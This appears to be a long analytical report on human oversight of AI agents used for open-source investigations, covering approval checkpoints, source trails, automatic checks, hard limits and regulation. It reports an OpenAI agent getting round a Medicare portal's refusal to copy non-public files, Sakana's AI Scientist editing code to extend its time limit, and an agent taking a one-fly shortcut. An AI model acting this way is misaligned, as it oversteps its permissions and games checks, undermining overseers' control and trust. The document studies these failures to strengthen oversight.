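Even a manageable number of checkpoints achieves little if the analyst approves every request without reading it. An agent that asked permission for all thirty-one tool calls would mostly be asking about harmless lookups, and she might stop reading before it reached the director. Seven stops make this less likely, though after hundreds of cases she could stop reading those requests too.

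Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. An analyst who approves a wrong match in five seconds clears her queue sooner and may not hear about the mistake for months.

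People can also go along with an agent after giving the question some thought. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make several choices about method, each between two defensible options. The researchers picked at random which option the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts.

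The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of those decisions, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study. Without any influence, the figure should have been about 50 per cent. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed.

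This differs somewhat from approval by habit, because the agent gave reasons for its choice. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake, and the experiment can't show how often people accept a wrong answer. The result is still a bad sign for the checkpoint where the analyst compares the two companies, because there too an agent argues for the option it prefers.

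The analysts weren't good judges of their own independence, either. In a survey afterwards, 52 per cent of respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. A regulator would therefore learn little by asking its analysts whether they think before they approve.

Asking the analyst to write down her own view before she sees the agent's may help somewhat. In the experiment, people kept 40 per cent of their stated preferences when the agent disagreed. A written first view would at least let the office see how often she changes her mind.

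The experiment also suggests that checkpoints could be made firmer by setting the standard for approval in advance. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation than on the choices about method. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts backed doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured something else. The researchers attributed the weaker influence to the final recommendation depending more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the programme. The medicines regulator could likewise set its standard before the investigation begins, such as requiring two independent records that connect the director to the social account. In the shop case the agent has only a similar name and a forum post, so the analyst would have to reject the match however well the agent argued for it.

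## The case for source trails and automatic checks

An analyst can require an agent to find two independent records only if she can see both and tell that neither copies the other. This suggests a different form of oversight, in which the office interrupts the agent less often and the agent leaves work that the analyst can retrace. Doubtful claims are marked so that she can decide where to look.

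In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue for something similar in agents that write scientific reports. They point out that such a report is easy to read but hard to trace, because tracing it means finding out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the sources conflict. They would judge an agent by how many of its claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report shows conflicts between sources, and how much effort the checking takes. A complete trail that takes a day to read would do badly on the last measure.

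In the pharmacy case, the seven approval requests would take the analyst 35 minutes, most of it spent on steps where nothing went wrong. If the finished report marked the company match as doubtful because two companies fit, she could spend the whole 35 minutes on that match. But by then the agent would already have looked through the sister's photographs, so even an office that prefers source trails would need to require approval for some searches.

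### The trail behind one claim

For the claim that the English company runs the shop, a usable source trail might look like this.

| Part of the trail | Entry | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The company's name, as the shop's terms of sale spell it | The software that runs the tools |
| Tool | Name search in the English register, then in the Cypriot one | The software |
| Time | 10:42 and 10:43 UTC, 6 October 2026 | The software |
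| Saved copies | The terms, the contact page and both sets of search results, each with a hash | The software |
| Exact passages | The name in the terms, the London address on the contact page, the entry in the English register | The agent, after which the software confirms that the words appear in the saved copies |
| Inference | The names match and the shop gives a London address, so this is the company in the terms | The agent |
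| Other candidates | A Cypriot company of the same name, filings not opened | The agent, which the software can compare with the search results |
| Confidence | Low, because both companies fit the name and the shop wrote the address itself | The agent |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

The right-hand column is there because an agent that keeps its own log can omit or misdescribe a search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats a record's origin and its protection against tampering as separate questions from its content. It found that few of the works report any such protection.

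They also separate what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. The forum post may well have led the agent to the director, but a stranger's remark doesn't establish that he owns anything. An ordinary log shows what the agent read before it made a claim, while a list of citations shows the sources it offers in support. The analyst needs both, because a source that appears only in the log may be what misled the agent.

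A claim that rests on other claims needs their source trails as well as its own. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, sets the rule that every claim must lead back through recorded steps to a source. The conclusion that the director "operates the shop" holds only if the company match and both account matches are correct. If the agent rates that conclusion "high" and the company match "low", software can flag the contradiction without any information about pharmacies.

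The confidence entry is the hardest to trust, although it is the easiest to fill in. If the agent's "90 per cent" matches are right only 70 per cent of the time, three independent matches will all be right about 34 per cent of the time, not the 73 per cent that the analyst would calculate from the agent's ratings. The office would have to compare those ratings with how past cases turned out before relying on them.

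### What human investigators have to keep

Human-rights investigators would recognize the upper half of the table. The Berkeley Protocol, first published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out how to handle online material that may end up in court. Under the protocol, investigators should keep the web address, the page's source code, a capture of the full page, any embedded files, a hash, and a note of who collected the material and when. They should also record who has handled it since.

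American intelligence rules have more to do with the lower half. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in finished reports and to describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its age and its possible bias. Directive 203 asks them to separate evidence from their assumptions and judgements and to explain how uncertain they are. The newer ICS 206-01 adds to these rules. An analyst who followed them would note that the London address came from a seller with a good reason to lie about it, but the agent's report has four citations and no such note.

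An agent needs a fuller record than a human investigator does of why it discarded a lead. If a lawyer asks a human investigator why she dropped a domain's earlier owner, her memory of the case provides some evidence. An agent asked the same question a month later writes a new explanation, which may have little to do with what happened at the time. The agent therefore has to record its reason in the trail when it discards the lead.

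### Two products and their makers' claims

Babel Street, which sells data and analysis software to intelligence and defence agencies, offers both checkpoints and trails in its product Insights Investigator. According to Help Net Security's *Babel Street targets AI-driven threats with new agentic investigation capabilities*, an analyst describes her aim in ordinary language and reviews a research plan before agents carry it out. The product also shows her the logic of the queries and the reasoning, and it keeps an audit trail. It has "human-controlled gates" and "Challenge Agents" that help test results before anyone acts on them.

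*Three Guiding Principles for the Development of OSINT Agentic Systems*, a post by Alach on the company's blog, explains the thinking behind this kind of design. Alach wants developers to log every action, link each finding to its source and let the analyst correct the plan before a long run begins. Reviewing the plan first is sensible, but it lets the analyst approve only a general direction, so she still needs the log to see what the agent did.

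Sahar makes a similar promise for OSiA, an agent that searches the web and social media and prepares filters for closer work in a tool called Cobalt. *Inside OSiA*, ai-PULSE's summary of a talk by two Sahar staff, says that every retrieval step is traceable, every source has a link and every decision can be audited. This is meant to let analysts inspect the evidence, challenge conclusions and redirect the inquiry.

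All of this comes from the vendors. Babel Street reports that early users cut their research time by more than half, and a customer at Mercyhurst University praises the speed. But neither company's description includes an error rate, and Babel Street's doesn't mention how often the Challenge Agents find a mistake or whether they look at different evidence from the agents they challenge. The time savings are also ambiguous, since analysts save time when they check less. A buyer would want results from an independent evaluator, but a standard test for the whole trail may be hard to find, because none of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued covers the full chain from source to final answer.

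### How an automatic check works

An automatic check starts by splitting the report into claims small enough to test. "The director, who founded the shop in 2019, operates it from London" contains at least three, and a source could support one and contradict another. The checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) divides a report into segments and extracts the statements that mention details such as people, places, dates and numbers. It keeps the surrounding text so that it can identify who a pronoun like "he" refers to.

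Next, the checker gathers evidence from the cited page or a new search. It compares this evidence with the claim and labels the claim "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". The "Unknown" label is important in investigations because a register may be offline or a seller may have deleted a page, and neither is evidence that the claim is false.

A good check opens the cited page to see whether it supports the claim, runs a fresh search to see whether the wider evidence does, and reports both results. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its checking model to give a separate verdict on each. In the shop case, the claim "a forum post names the director as the owner" would pass the first test, but "the director is the owner" should be rated "Unknown" at best on the second.

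Finally, the software rewrites the claim or flags it for the analyst. It might change "operates the shop" to "is the sole director of an English company with the same name as the one in the shop's terms", which the records support. The trail should also keep the original wording, because an analyst who sees only the corrected sentence won't know that the agent claimed more than the records supported, and may trust its other claims too much.

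In *Verify-and-Edit*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this on GPT-3. They had the model answer each question five times. If a majority agreed, the software left the answer alone. Otherwise, it wrote a question to test each sentence of the model's reasoning, searched for the answer and rewrote the sentence. The model then answered the original question again from the corrected reasoning.

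The test question needed careful wording, because a search that contains the mistake tends to return pages about it. The regulator's checker should therefore search for "which company runs this shop?" without naming the English company.

Palmieri and colleagues cite Verify-and-Edit's gains of 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points on two sets of general-knowledge questions, and stress that these are not results on OSINT. The system raised accuracy from 31.2 to 35.7 per cent on the first set, using Wikipedia, and from 27.7 to 33.6 per cent on the second, using Google. It still got about two in three questions wrong on each set. When it was given paragraphs that included the right evidence for the first set, its accuracy reached 56.8 per cent, so a large part of the difficulty was finding the evidence.

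The model is obsolete, but two of the lessons probably still apply. First, a mistake that the model makes consistently never reaches the checking stage. Second, more checking isn't always better. When Zhao and colleagues had the software edit answers on which the model mostly agreed with itself, accuracy fell, probably because the software was making correct answers wrong.

### How often citations hold up

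Software is good at finding dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a test of the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. The researchers concluded that these pages had probably never existed. Giving three models a link-checking tool cut the share of dead links from as much as 16 per cent to below 1 per cent. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

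In an investigation, this test could wrongly count a real source as fabricated. Many obscure pages are missing from the Wayback Machine, and a counterfeit pharmacy may take its own pages down within weeks. If it deletes a page soon after the agent reads it, the page could look invented. A copy saved when the agent read the page would show that it existed.

A citation can also have a working link and still not support its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then compared the claims with the pages cited for them. For the leading commercial models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. An analyst who checks only that a citation opens a page about the right company would miss most of these failures.

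The share of claims that the cited pages supported also fell as the agents searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, it was about 80 per cent for both models in this part of the study. With a limit of 30, close to the 31 calls in the shop case, it was 43 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, it was 17 and 58 per cent respectively.

These percentages may be too harsh. A model judged the claims and failed any that the cited page didn't address or left unclear. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though it may not have been meant to cover them all. Newer models have since replaced both models in the search experiment. Still, the drop is large, and it complicates the obvious remedy for the agent's early stop, which is to have it open the other thirty-five sister sites. Doing so could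 turn up the missing evidence but also weaken the connection between the agent's claims and their sources.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source research systems in which agents search, write notes and pass them to a lead agent. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, citations supported 58.7 per cent of the claims that needed them. In the other two, the figures were 28.5 and 7.1 per cent. The researchers traced each bad claim back through the notes to the agent that introduced the error.

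AI-Q made few errors when it copied a passage from a single page. Its note-writing agents, which combined several pages, made errors in 70.8 per cent of the sentences sampled. Even so, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the lead agent. Most of those were citation errors, and about three in ten were fabrications.

When Hirsch and colleagues gave the lead agent the original passages instead of the notes, the share of supported claims in a larger sample rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked about as well. Each figure has a standard error of roughly four points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance. But the result fits the rest of their evidence, and it supports attaching the exact passage to each claim from the start. An agent that looks for citations after finishing its research, like the one Anthropic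 described in 2025, has to reconstruct the link between claim and source.

### A good trail to a wrong answer

A source trail can be complete and still lead to a false claim. If the rival seller wrote the forum post, the saved copy is still genuine, the hash matches and the passage supports the sentence that cites it. A new search may not help, because the rival can post the same story on three forums, and software that counts pages will treat the posts as three sources even though they all come from the rival.

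Even so, a trail makes such a lie easier to trace and undo. The analyst can see that the identification relies on an anonymous post, when the account first appeared, and whether the other posts share its wording. If the office learns a year later that the post was fake, it can find every case that relied on it. This is an advantage over a bare report, though the correction may come too late for the director.

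The agent's stated reason may also differ from its real one. It might settle on the director because of the forum post and then write that it relied on the company records. This hardly matters for the claim itself, because whether the records establish that he runs the shop doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. It matters more for collection decisions, because the only evidence of why the agent discarded the earlier owner is what the agent wrote.

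The office can partly test whether the agent relied on the forum post to name the director. It can remove the post from the context saved just before the agent named him, then restart the agent from there several times. If the agent stops naming him, the identification depended on the post.

A second model used to check the first can make the same mistake. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues gave eight models the same file on an invented group. Many inferred that the group might be in Iceland because it had registered its domain through a company there. That is weak evidence, since people choose such companies to hide where they are. An analyst who took a vote among the models could have become more confident in a guess.

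How much a second model helps depends on how often it misses the same wrong claims as the first. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong claims and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same claims, the second adds nothing. Baloyi and colleagues recommend checking results with several models, but they didn't test whether this helps.

When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, all eight models flagged the Iceland inference as possibly wrong. This is some support for self-reflection, in which an agent reviews its own work before finishing. But if a model flags a claim whenever someone asks, the analyst learns little about which claims to doubt. Self-reflection can also be circular. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the system by Shen and colleagues compares its output with its own knowledge graph. Output based on a wrong link in the graph could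 therefore pass the check. Rasheed and colleagues see the same weakness in reviewer agents that work from the writer's evidence, because such agents can check whether the story is consistent but not whether the writer missed something.

The best reply is to use different kinds of checks. A second model should research the same question without seeing the first model's answer. Ordinary code, which doesn't share a language model's assumptions, can confirm that a quotation appears in the saved page or that a company number exists. Neither check would prove that two similar names belong to the same person.

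A high mark for traceability doesn't guarantee sound judgement either. Baloyi and colleagues gave Meta's model their top rating for linking evidence to claims. When they asked it for a summary that presented the invented group as a threat, it wrote one, although nothing in the file supported that description.

### Who reads the trail?

A source trail helps only if someone reads it, and reading one takes a while. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists each reviewed 20 research runs, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. Reviewing all 20 took one person 25 to 50 hours, or roughly 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run.

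The shop investigation is much shorter. If its report contained 20 claims, the analyst would have 51 items to read. At the specialists' pace of 10 to 20 seconds per item, she would finish in about 8 to 17 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for seven checkpoints. Twenty seconds is enough to see whether a passage matches a sentence, but probably not enough to decide between an English company and a Cypriot one.

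The trail also keeps things that the office shouldn't have. A full copy of what the agent opened includes the photographs of the director's sister. These are part of the evidence of the breach, but keeping them makes it worse. One compromise is to delete the images and keep the address, the time and the hash. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy as an open problem.

Marking the doubtful claims should cut the reading to a manageable amount if the marks are fairly accurate. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic judge chose the same label as human annotators, out of six options, for 76 per cent of 50 sentences. Agreement with humans is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because in *DeepFact* (2026) experts judging claims in their own fields were right only 60.8 per cent of the time.

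Suppose that 4 of the 20 claims in the shop report are unsupported, and that the checker flags 3 of them along with 4 of the 16 sound ones. This helps the analyst, who now has 7 claims to examine instead of 20. But the fourth unsupported claim has no flag, and it looks safer than before because it seems to have passed a test. At 200 such cases a day, 200 unsupported claims would reach the analysts unflagged each day. The office could have analysts read a few randomly chosen unflagged claims in every report, but as with Haystack's posts, a sample would miss most of the errors.

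## The case that an analyst's review is not enough

Checkpoints and source trails both depend on an analyst noticing a problem in time to act on it. Some researchers and campaigners think this is too much to expect of her. They want permissions, institutions and laws to determine in advance what an agent can access and what anyone may do with its findings, so that some mistakes become impossible, or at least less harmful, even when nobody is paying attention.

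Passi and Singh (2026) make part of this case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork for Data & Society, an American research institute. They object to companies that give users a pause button or an approval prompt and then treat those users as the safety mechanism. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done. When the agent fails, that user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure that others shaped.

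### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agent without watching it work, and then examines the output, the logs and the failures.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates each fly's average speed and then averages those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically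 wrong".

This is good evidence that checking the answer isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against human review, because people found the shortcut by reviewing the agent's steps. Those people had designed the task and knew the right method. Passi and Singh don't count how many such shortcuts the team found or missed, so the case can't show how well this kind of review works.

In another task, the agent had to decide whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air. The lead researcher could quickly check for errors by looking at whether the lines for the left and right legs alternated on a plot, as the legs do when a fly walks. But this check misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

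The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt exposed the agent's bad assumptions by making it choose its own method, while a detailed prompt risked giving it the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. An analyst has a similar problem. If she has to spell out every step of the search for the shop's owner, she might as well do the search herself.

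### What a reviewer needs

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of its steps, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three. The builders of the systems they observed emphasised intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work.

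In post-hoc auditing, the user waits until the agent has finished and then reconstructs what it did. This can take a long time even for a simple task. In one test, five cooperating agents were given a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

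Real-time monitoring also gives the user too much information, and the agent keeps working while the user reads. Passi and Singh would prefer that builders show a few important cues, such as the alternating legs, instead of a scrolling log of everything.

Steering takes place before the run. It includes guidance, such as supplying context or revising the plan with the agent, and configuration, which sets the services the agent can reach, the number of tool calls it can make and the actions that need approval. Configuration reduces the reviewer's burden more than any other measure in their account, because a cap on tool calls still applies when the user is away.

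Their recommendations divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, explain what each control does, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Before adopting an agent, deployers should secure access to logs and the right to an independent review. They should also define in advance what counts as an incident, specify who can halt the agent, revoke its passwords or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training. Teams and whole organisations also need their own review procedures.

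Most of these changes would improve human review rather than replace it, and Passi and Singh don't report testing any of them. Their fieldwork supports the claim that reviewers need better conditions, but the stronger claim that review can't be the main safeguard needs other evidence.

### From fruit flies to suspects

Investigations have close equivalents of the proxy fly and the one-frame error. In the first, an agent names the right director because of a forum post that happens to be true. If the office checks only the name, it will trust the agent's method in the next case, where the post may be false. In the second, an agent reads Moscow times as London times, which shifts every post by two or three hours, so a man who was on a plane appears to have been at his keyboard.

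However, the laboratory has advantages that investigators lack. Its scientists know the right answer, agree on the method and can repeat the analysis without intruding on anyone. The regulator's analyst doesn't know who runs the shop, and there is no standard rule for how much evidence is needed to conclude that two similar names belong to the same man. Unlike flies, a seller may also try to deceive the analyst, and one who knows what analysts look for can create an account that passes the quick check.

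These differences make review harder in an investigation and strengthen the argument for fixed limits, but they also make the limits harder to write. Unlike the laboratory, which can list the files its agent will need, the regulator can't list the forty sister sites before its agent finds them.

### Limits that don't rely on vigilance

A limit of this kind has to be in the software that runs the agent's tools, where the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system for automating research, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long. A prohibition in the prompt is weaker still, because the agent can misread or ignore it.

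The regulator could set four limits for its web-shop cases.

| Limit | How the office enforces it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed sources | The software opens only listed registers, archives and kinds of public page | A rival's false post on an allowed forum |
| No logins | The agent has no passwords, and the software blocks sign-in and sign-up forms | Private files on a site that protects them badly |
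| A cap on personal data | The software opens the accounts of at most two people per case | Relatives who appear on an approved person's page |
| No action on an unreviewed identity attribution | The case system won't send a letter or a referral until a reviewer has signed | A wrong name that the reviewer approved |

The list of allowed sources can include rules as well as web addresses. For example, a rule could let the software open any site whose domain record contains the 2023 e-mail address. The software can check this without an analyst, and the rule covers all forty sister sites.

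The cap on personal data matters even if no analyst looks at what the agent collected. Marion Oswald, who co-wrote a study of public attitudes to data collection for national security, told Computer Weekly that collection without consent is always intrusive, even when the analysis is automated and no one sees the data. An agent that opened the accounts of six people in each of 200 cases a day would examine 1,200 people daily. A cap of two people per case would reduce that to 400. The software can count accounts reliably but would have more trouble counting people, because the agent may not detect that two accounts belong to the same person.

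The office may not act on an agent's identification of a person until an analyst has reviewed it. This keeps a wrong name in the file, where it does less damage than in a letter to the police, but only if the analyst reviews carefully. A stricter rule would let the office act only if a record that the agent didn't find, such as payment details that a bank had to disclose, also identified the same person. A careless review alone could then no longer lead investigators to the wrong person.

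Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is moving in this direction for agents in general. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to match permissions and approvals to the risk. The regulator points to limits on tools, human approval for high-risk actions and "least-privilege" access, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. It also suggests registering each agent with an owner and a set purpose. These are early expectations, and Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the date for the ICO's guidance.

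### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. This agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. It was gathering public information to answer a question, much as an OSINT agent does, though it wasn't an OSINT product and wasn't investigating anyone.

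Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an AI agent was refused data by a data portal, then found a way round the restriction and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The statistics were aggregated, and the Australian government believes the agent saw no personal data.

OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It e-mailed the government 30 days after that, at a general address. Australia's systems had missed the breach too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

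Some of the limits in the table would not have prevented this. Almost any list of allowed sources would include a government statistics portal, and a ban on logins would have helped only if getting round the restriction involved a password. A more useful rule would require the software to treat a refusal as final, block the site for the rest of the run and alert a person. That is easy when a site sends a standard "access denied" code, but if the site instead displays a page explaining that the data isn't available, the software has to recognise that the page is a refusal.

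According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting of such incidents, and it is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

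These requirements resemble the four components in *The Oversight Fallacy*, and Passi and Singh cite legal research on the Act to support their framework. Both the Act and the framework address the conditions for review. A builder could meet part of the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but an analyst can read the warning and still accept a bad match.

Whether an OSINT agent counts as high-risk depends on who uses it and for what. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the reliability of evidence or to profile people during criminal investigations. If the medicines regulator has powers to investigate crimes, its agent could well count as high-risk, though the same agent probably wouldn't if a newspaper used it to find the same seller.

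Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a stranger's face with a database of faces. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases if they consider it disproportionate.

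The rule would not help the director, because the agent never compared faces. A mistake could still harm him just as much. The regulator could still have a second person verify every identity judgement. With three judgements per case, five minutes each and 200 cases a day, this would take about seven more people. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict, or she may just agree with it.

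These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An intelligence service can therefore run an OSINT agent for these purposes without meeting Article 14, though its own country's law may require something similar.

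### Britain's intelligence agencies

Britain is outside the EU, and its agencies have their own exemptions. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), by the London campaign group Privacy International, concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data. Likely uses include mapping relationships, predicting movements and identifying targets. Mapping relationships and identifying targets involve the kind of judgement that went wrong in the shop case.

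The agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data-protection, human-rights and equality law. Privacy International also finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs their surveillance powers. The organisation wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

The findings about the law are better supported than those about what the agencies do. Anyone can read the Act, but the researchers had to infer the uses of AI from limited public information, practice in other countries and what the tools can do. As Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* (2026) points out, people can't use freedom-of-information requests to get answers from the agencies. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether an agency's analysts review anything.

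The government has more confidence in the current arrangements. A week after Privacy International published its research, *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference* (Jarvis, 2026) praised the Investigatory Powers Act and the independent commissioner's office that oversees the use of these powers. Both sides could be partly right, because a commissioner can inspect an agency thoroughly but still have to apply a law with gaps.

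### Someone has to notice

For rules to work, someone has to notice when an agent breaks them. OpenAI had not intended its agent to enter the Medicare files, but its intention made no practical difference for eight weeks.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access, to a crime-statistics database in the state. This supports the reply, but it doesn't put the burden back on the analyst, since software raised the alarm. It is also the company's own account, and a quick response to one incident doesn't show how many others the alarm missed.

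Searching old records has the same weakness. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Nobody can read that many records, so software presumably searched most of them, and it could find only what its designers had designed it to detect.

Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. Australia's plan seems designed to address this. HeadTopics reports that companies would get some protection from penalties if they reported incidents promptly, while the proposed offence of failing to prevent incidents would make it riskier not to look. The government hasn't yet decided how quickly companies would have to report.

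The other reply is that tight limits prevent useful findings. Many social platforms show some posts only to members, so an agent that can't log in will miss evidence that a human investigator with an authorised account could see. Suppose also that the Cypriot company's filings name the director's sister as the owner. If the software applied the office's ban on collecting material about relatives to every page with her name on it, the ban would hide the person who runs the shop. Sellers who learned of the ban could register their companies to relatives to exploit it.

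A narrower rule would work better here. The office could allow company filings about anyone, since they are public records of who runs a business, and still block relatives' photographs and personal accounts. It could also let the analyst approve exceptions, though she might start approving them by habit.

The regulator could estimate how many more sellers the agent would miss under the limits by rerunning closed cases with the limits switched on. If the agent found the right owner in 80 of 100 cases without the limits and in 70 with them, it would miss ten more sellers. The regulator would then have to weigh those ten against the wrong names that the limits prevented and the uninvolved people whose accounts the agent never opened.

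## Whether analysts catch the errors they are shown

Even when an agent's actions are limited, a person still has to make some decisions. In the shop case, nobody may act on the director's name until a reviewer has signed, so much depends on whether she would notice that the name is wrong.

In the most comparable studies, people caught between about a fifth and two-thirds of the errors they were shown. None of these studies tested intelligence analysts reviewing an OSINT agent's work, so the range is only a rough guide to how well analysts would do.

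### Ten threat hunters and 560 judgements

In the experiment closest to OSINT work, which Palmieri and colleagues cover in their survey, ten threat hunters each read 56 texts about security threats and labelled each text as true or fake. Half of the texts came from real sources, and a machine had written the rest. The participants had between 2 and 30 years of experience in computer security, with an average of 15. They worked alone and couldn't use a search engine.

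In 280 judgements of fake texts, they recognised the fake only 60 times, a detection rate of 21 per cent. They also rejected real texts in 74 of 280 judgements, a false-rejection rate of 26 per cent, so they were slightly more suspicious of the real texts than of the fakes. Of the 426 texts they accepted, 220 were fake. That is a residual error rate of 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they had simply accepted everything. (The published paper also gives an overall accuracy of 36.8 per cent, but its own counts come to 47.5 per cent.)

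Ten people is a small sample, and a few unusually persuasive texts could have shifted the figures. But the detection rate is so low that these professionals probably couldn't recognise a fake report just by reading it.

The experiment is much weaker evidence on how an analyst would review an agent. The regulator's analyst can open the company register and look into the forum post, and she may have a source trail, while the threat hunters had only the text. But they had advantages too. They knew they were looking for fakes, and half of the texts were fake. Most of the claims the analyst reads are sound, and she has no particular reason to suspect any one of them. The fakes the threat hunters caught also tended to contain more language errors, and current models make far fewer of those.

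### Acceptance rates and first impressions

Other studies of security and intelligence professionals are less useful here because they measured something other than error detection. *Evaluating the Usability of LLMs in Threat Intelligence Enrichment* (Srikanth, Hasanuzzaman and Meem, 2024) examined how easy five chatbots were to use for working with threat data. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the chatbots have changed and professionals are probably more familiar with them than the study's ten participants were.

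The paper itself contains an error much like the one in the shop case. It describes the chatbot Copilot as a programming language for monitoring systems such as avionics, but that language is a different product with the same name.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected models' output on tasks such as attributing an attack. They accepted more output from stronger models. Like the expert grades in *CyberThreat-Eval*, these acceptance rates measure the models' performance, not the analysts' ability to catch errors.

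*SmartBook* (2023) describes software that drafts situation reports and draws on interviews and design sessions with intelligence analysts. The ten analysts interviewed had government and military experience, and they disagreed about how much analysts should train and guide such software. The interviews are useful for design, but they didn't test whether the analysts would find a mistake in a draft. Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts didn't test this either, because it included no errors for them to catch.

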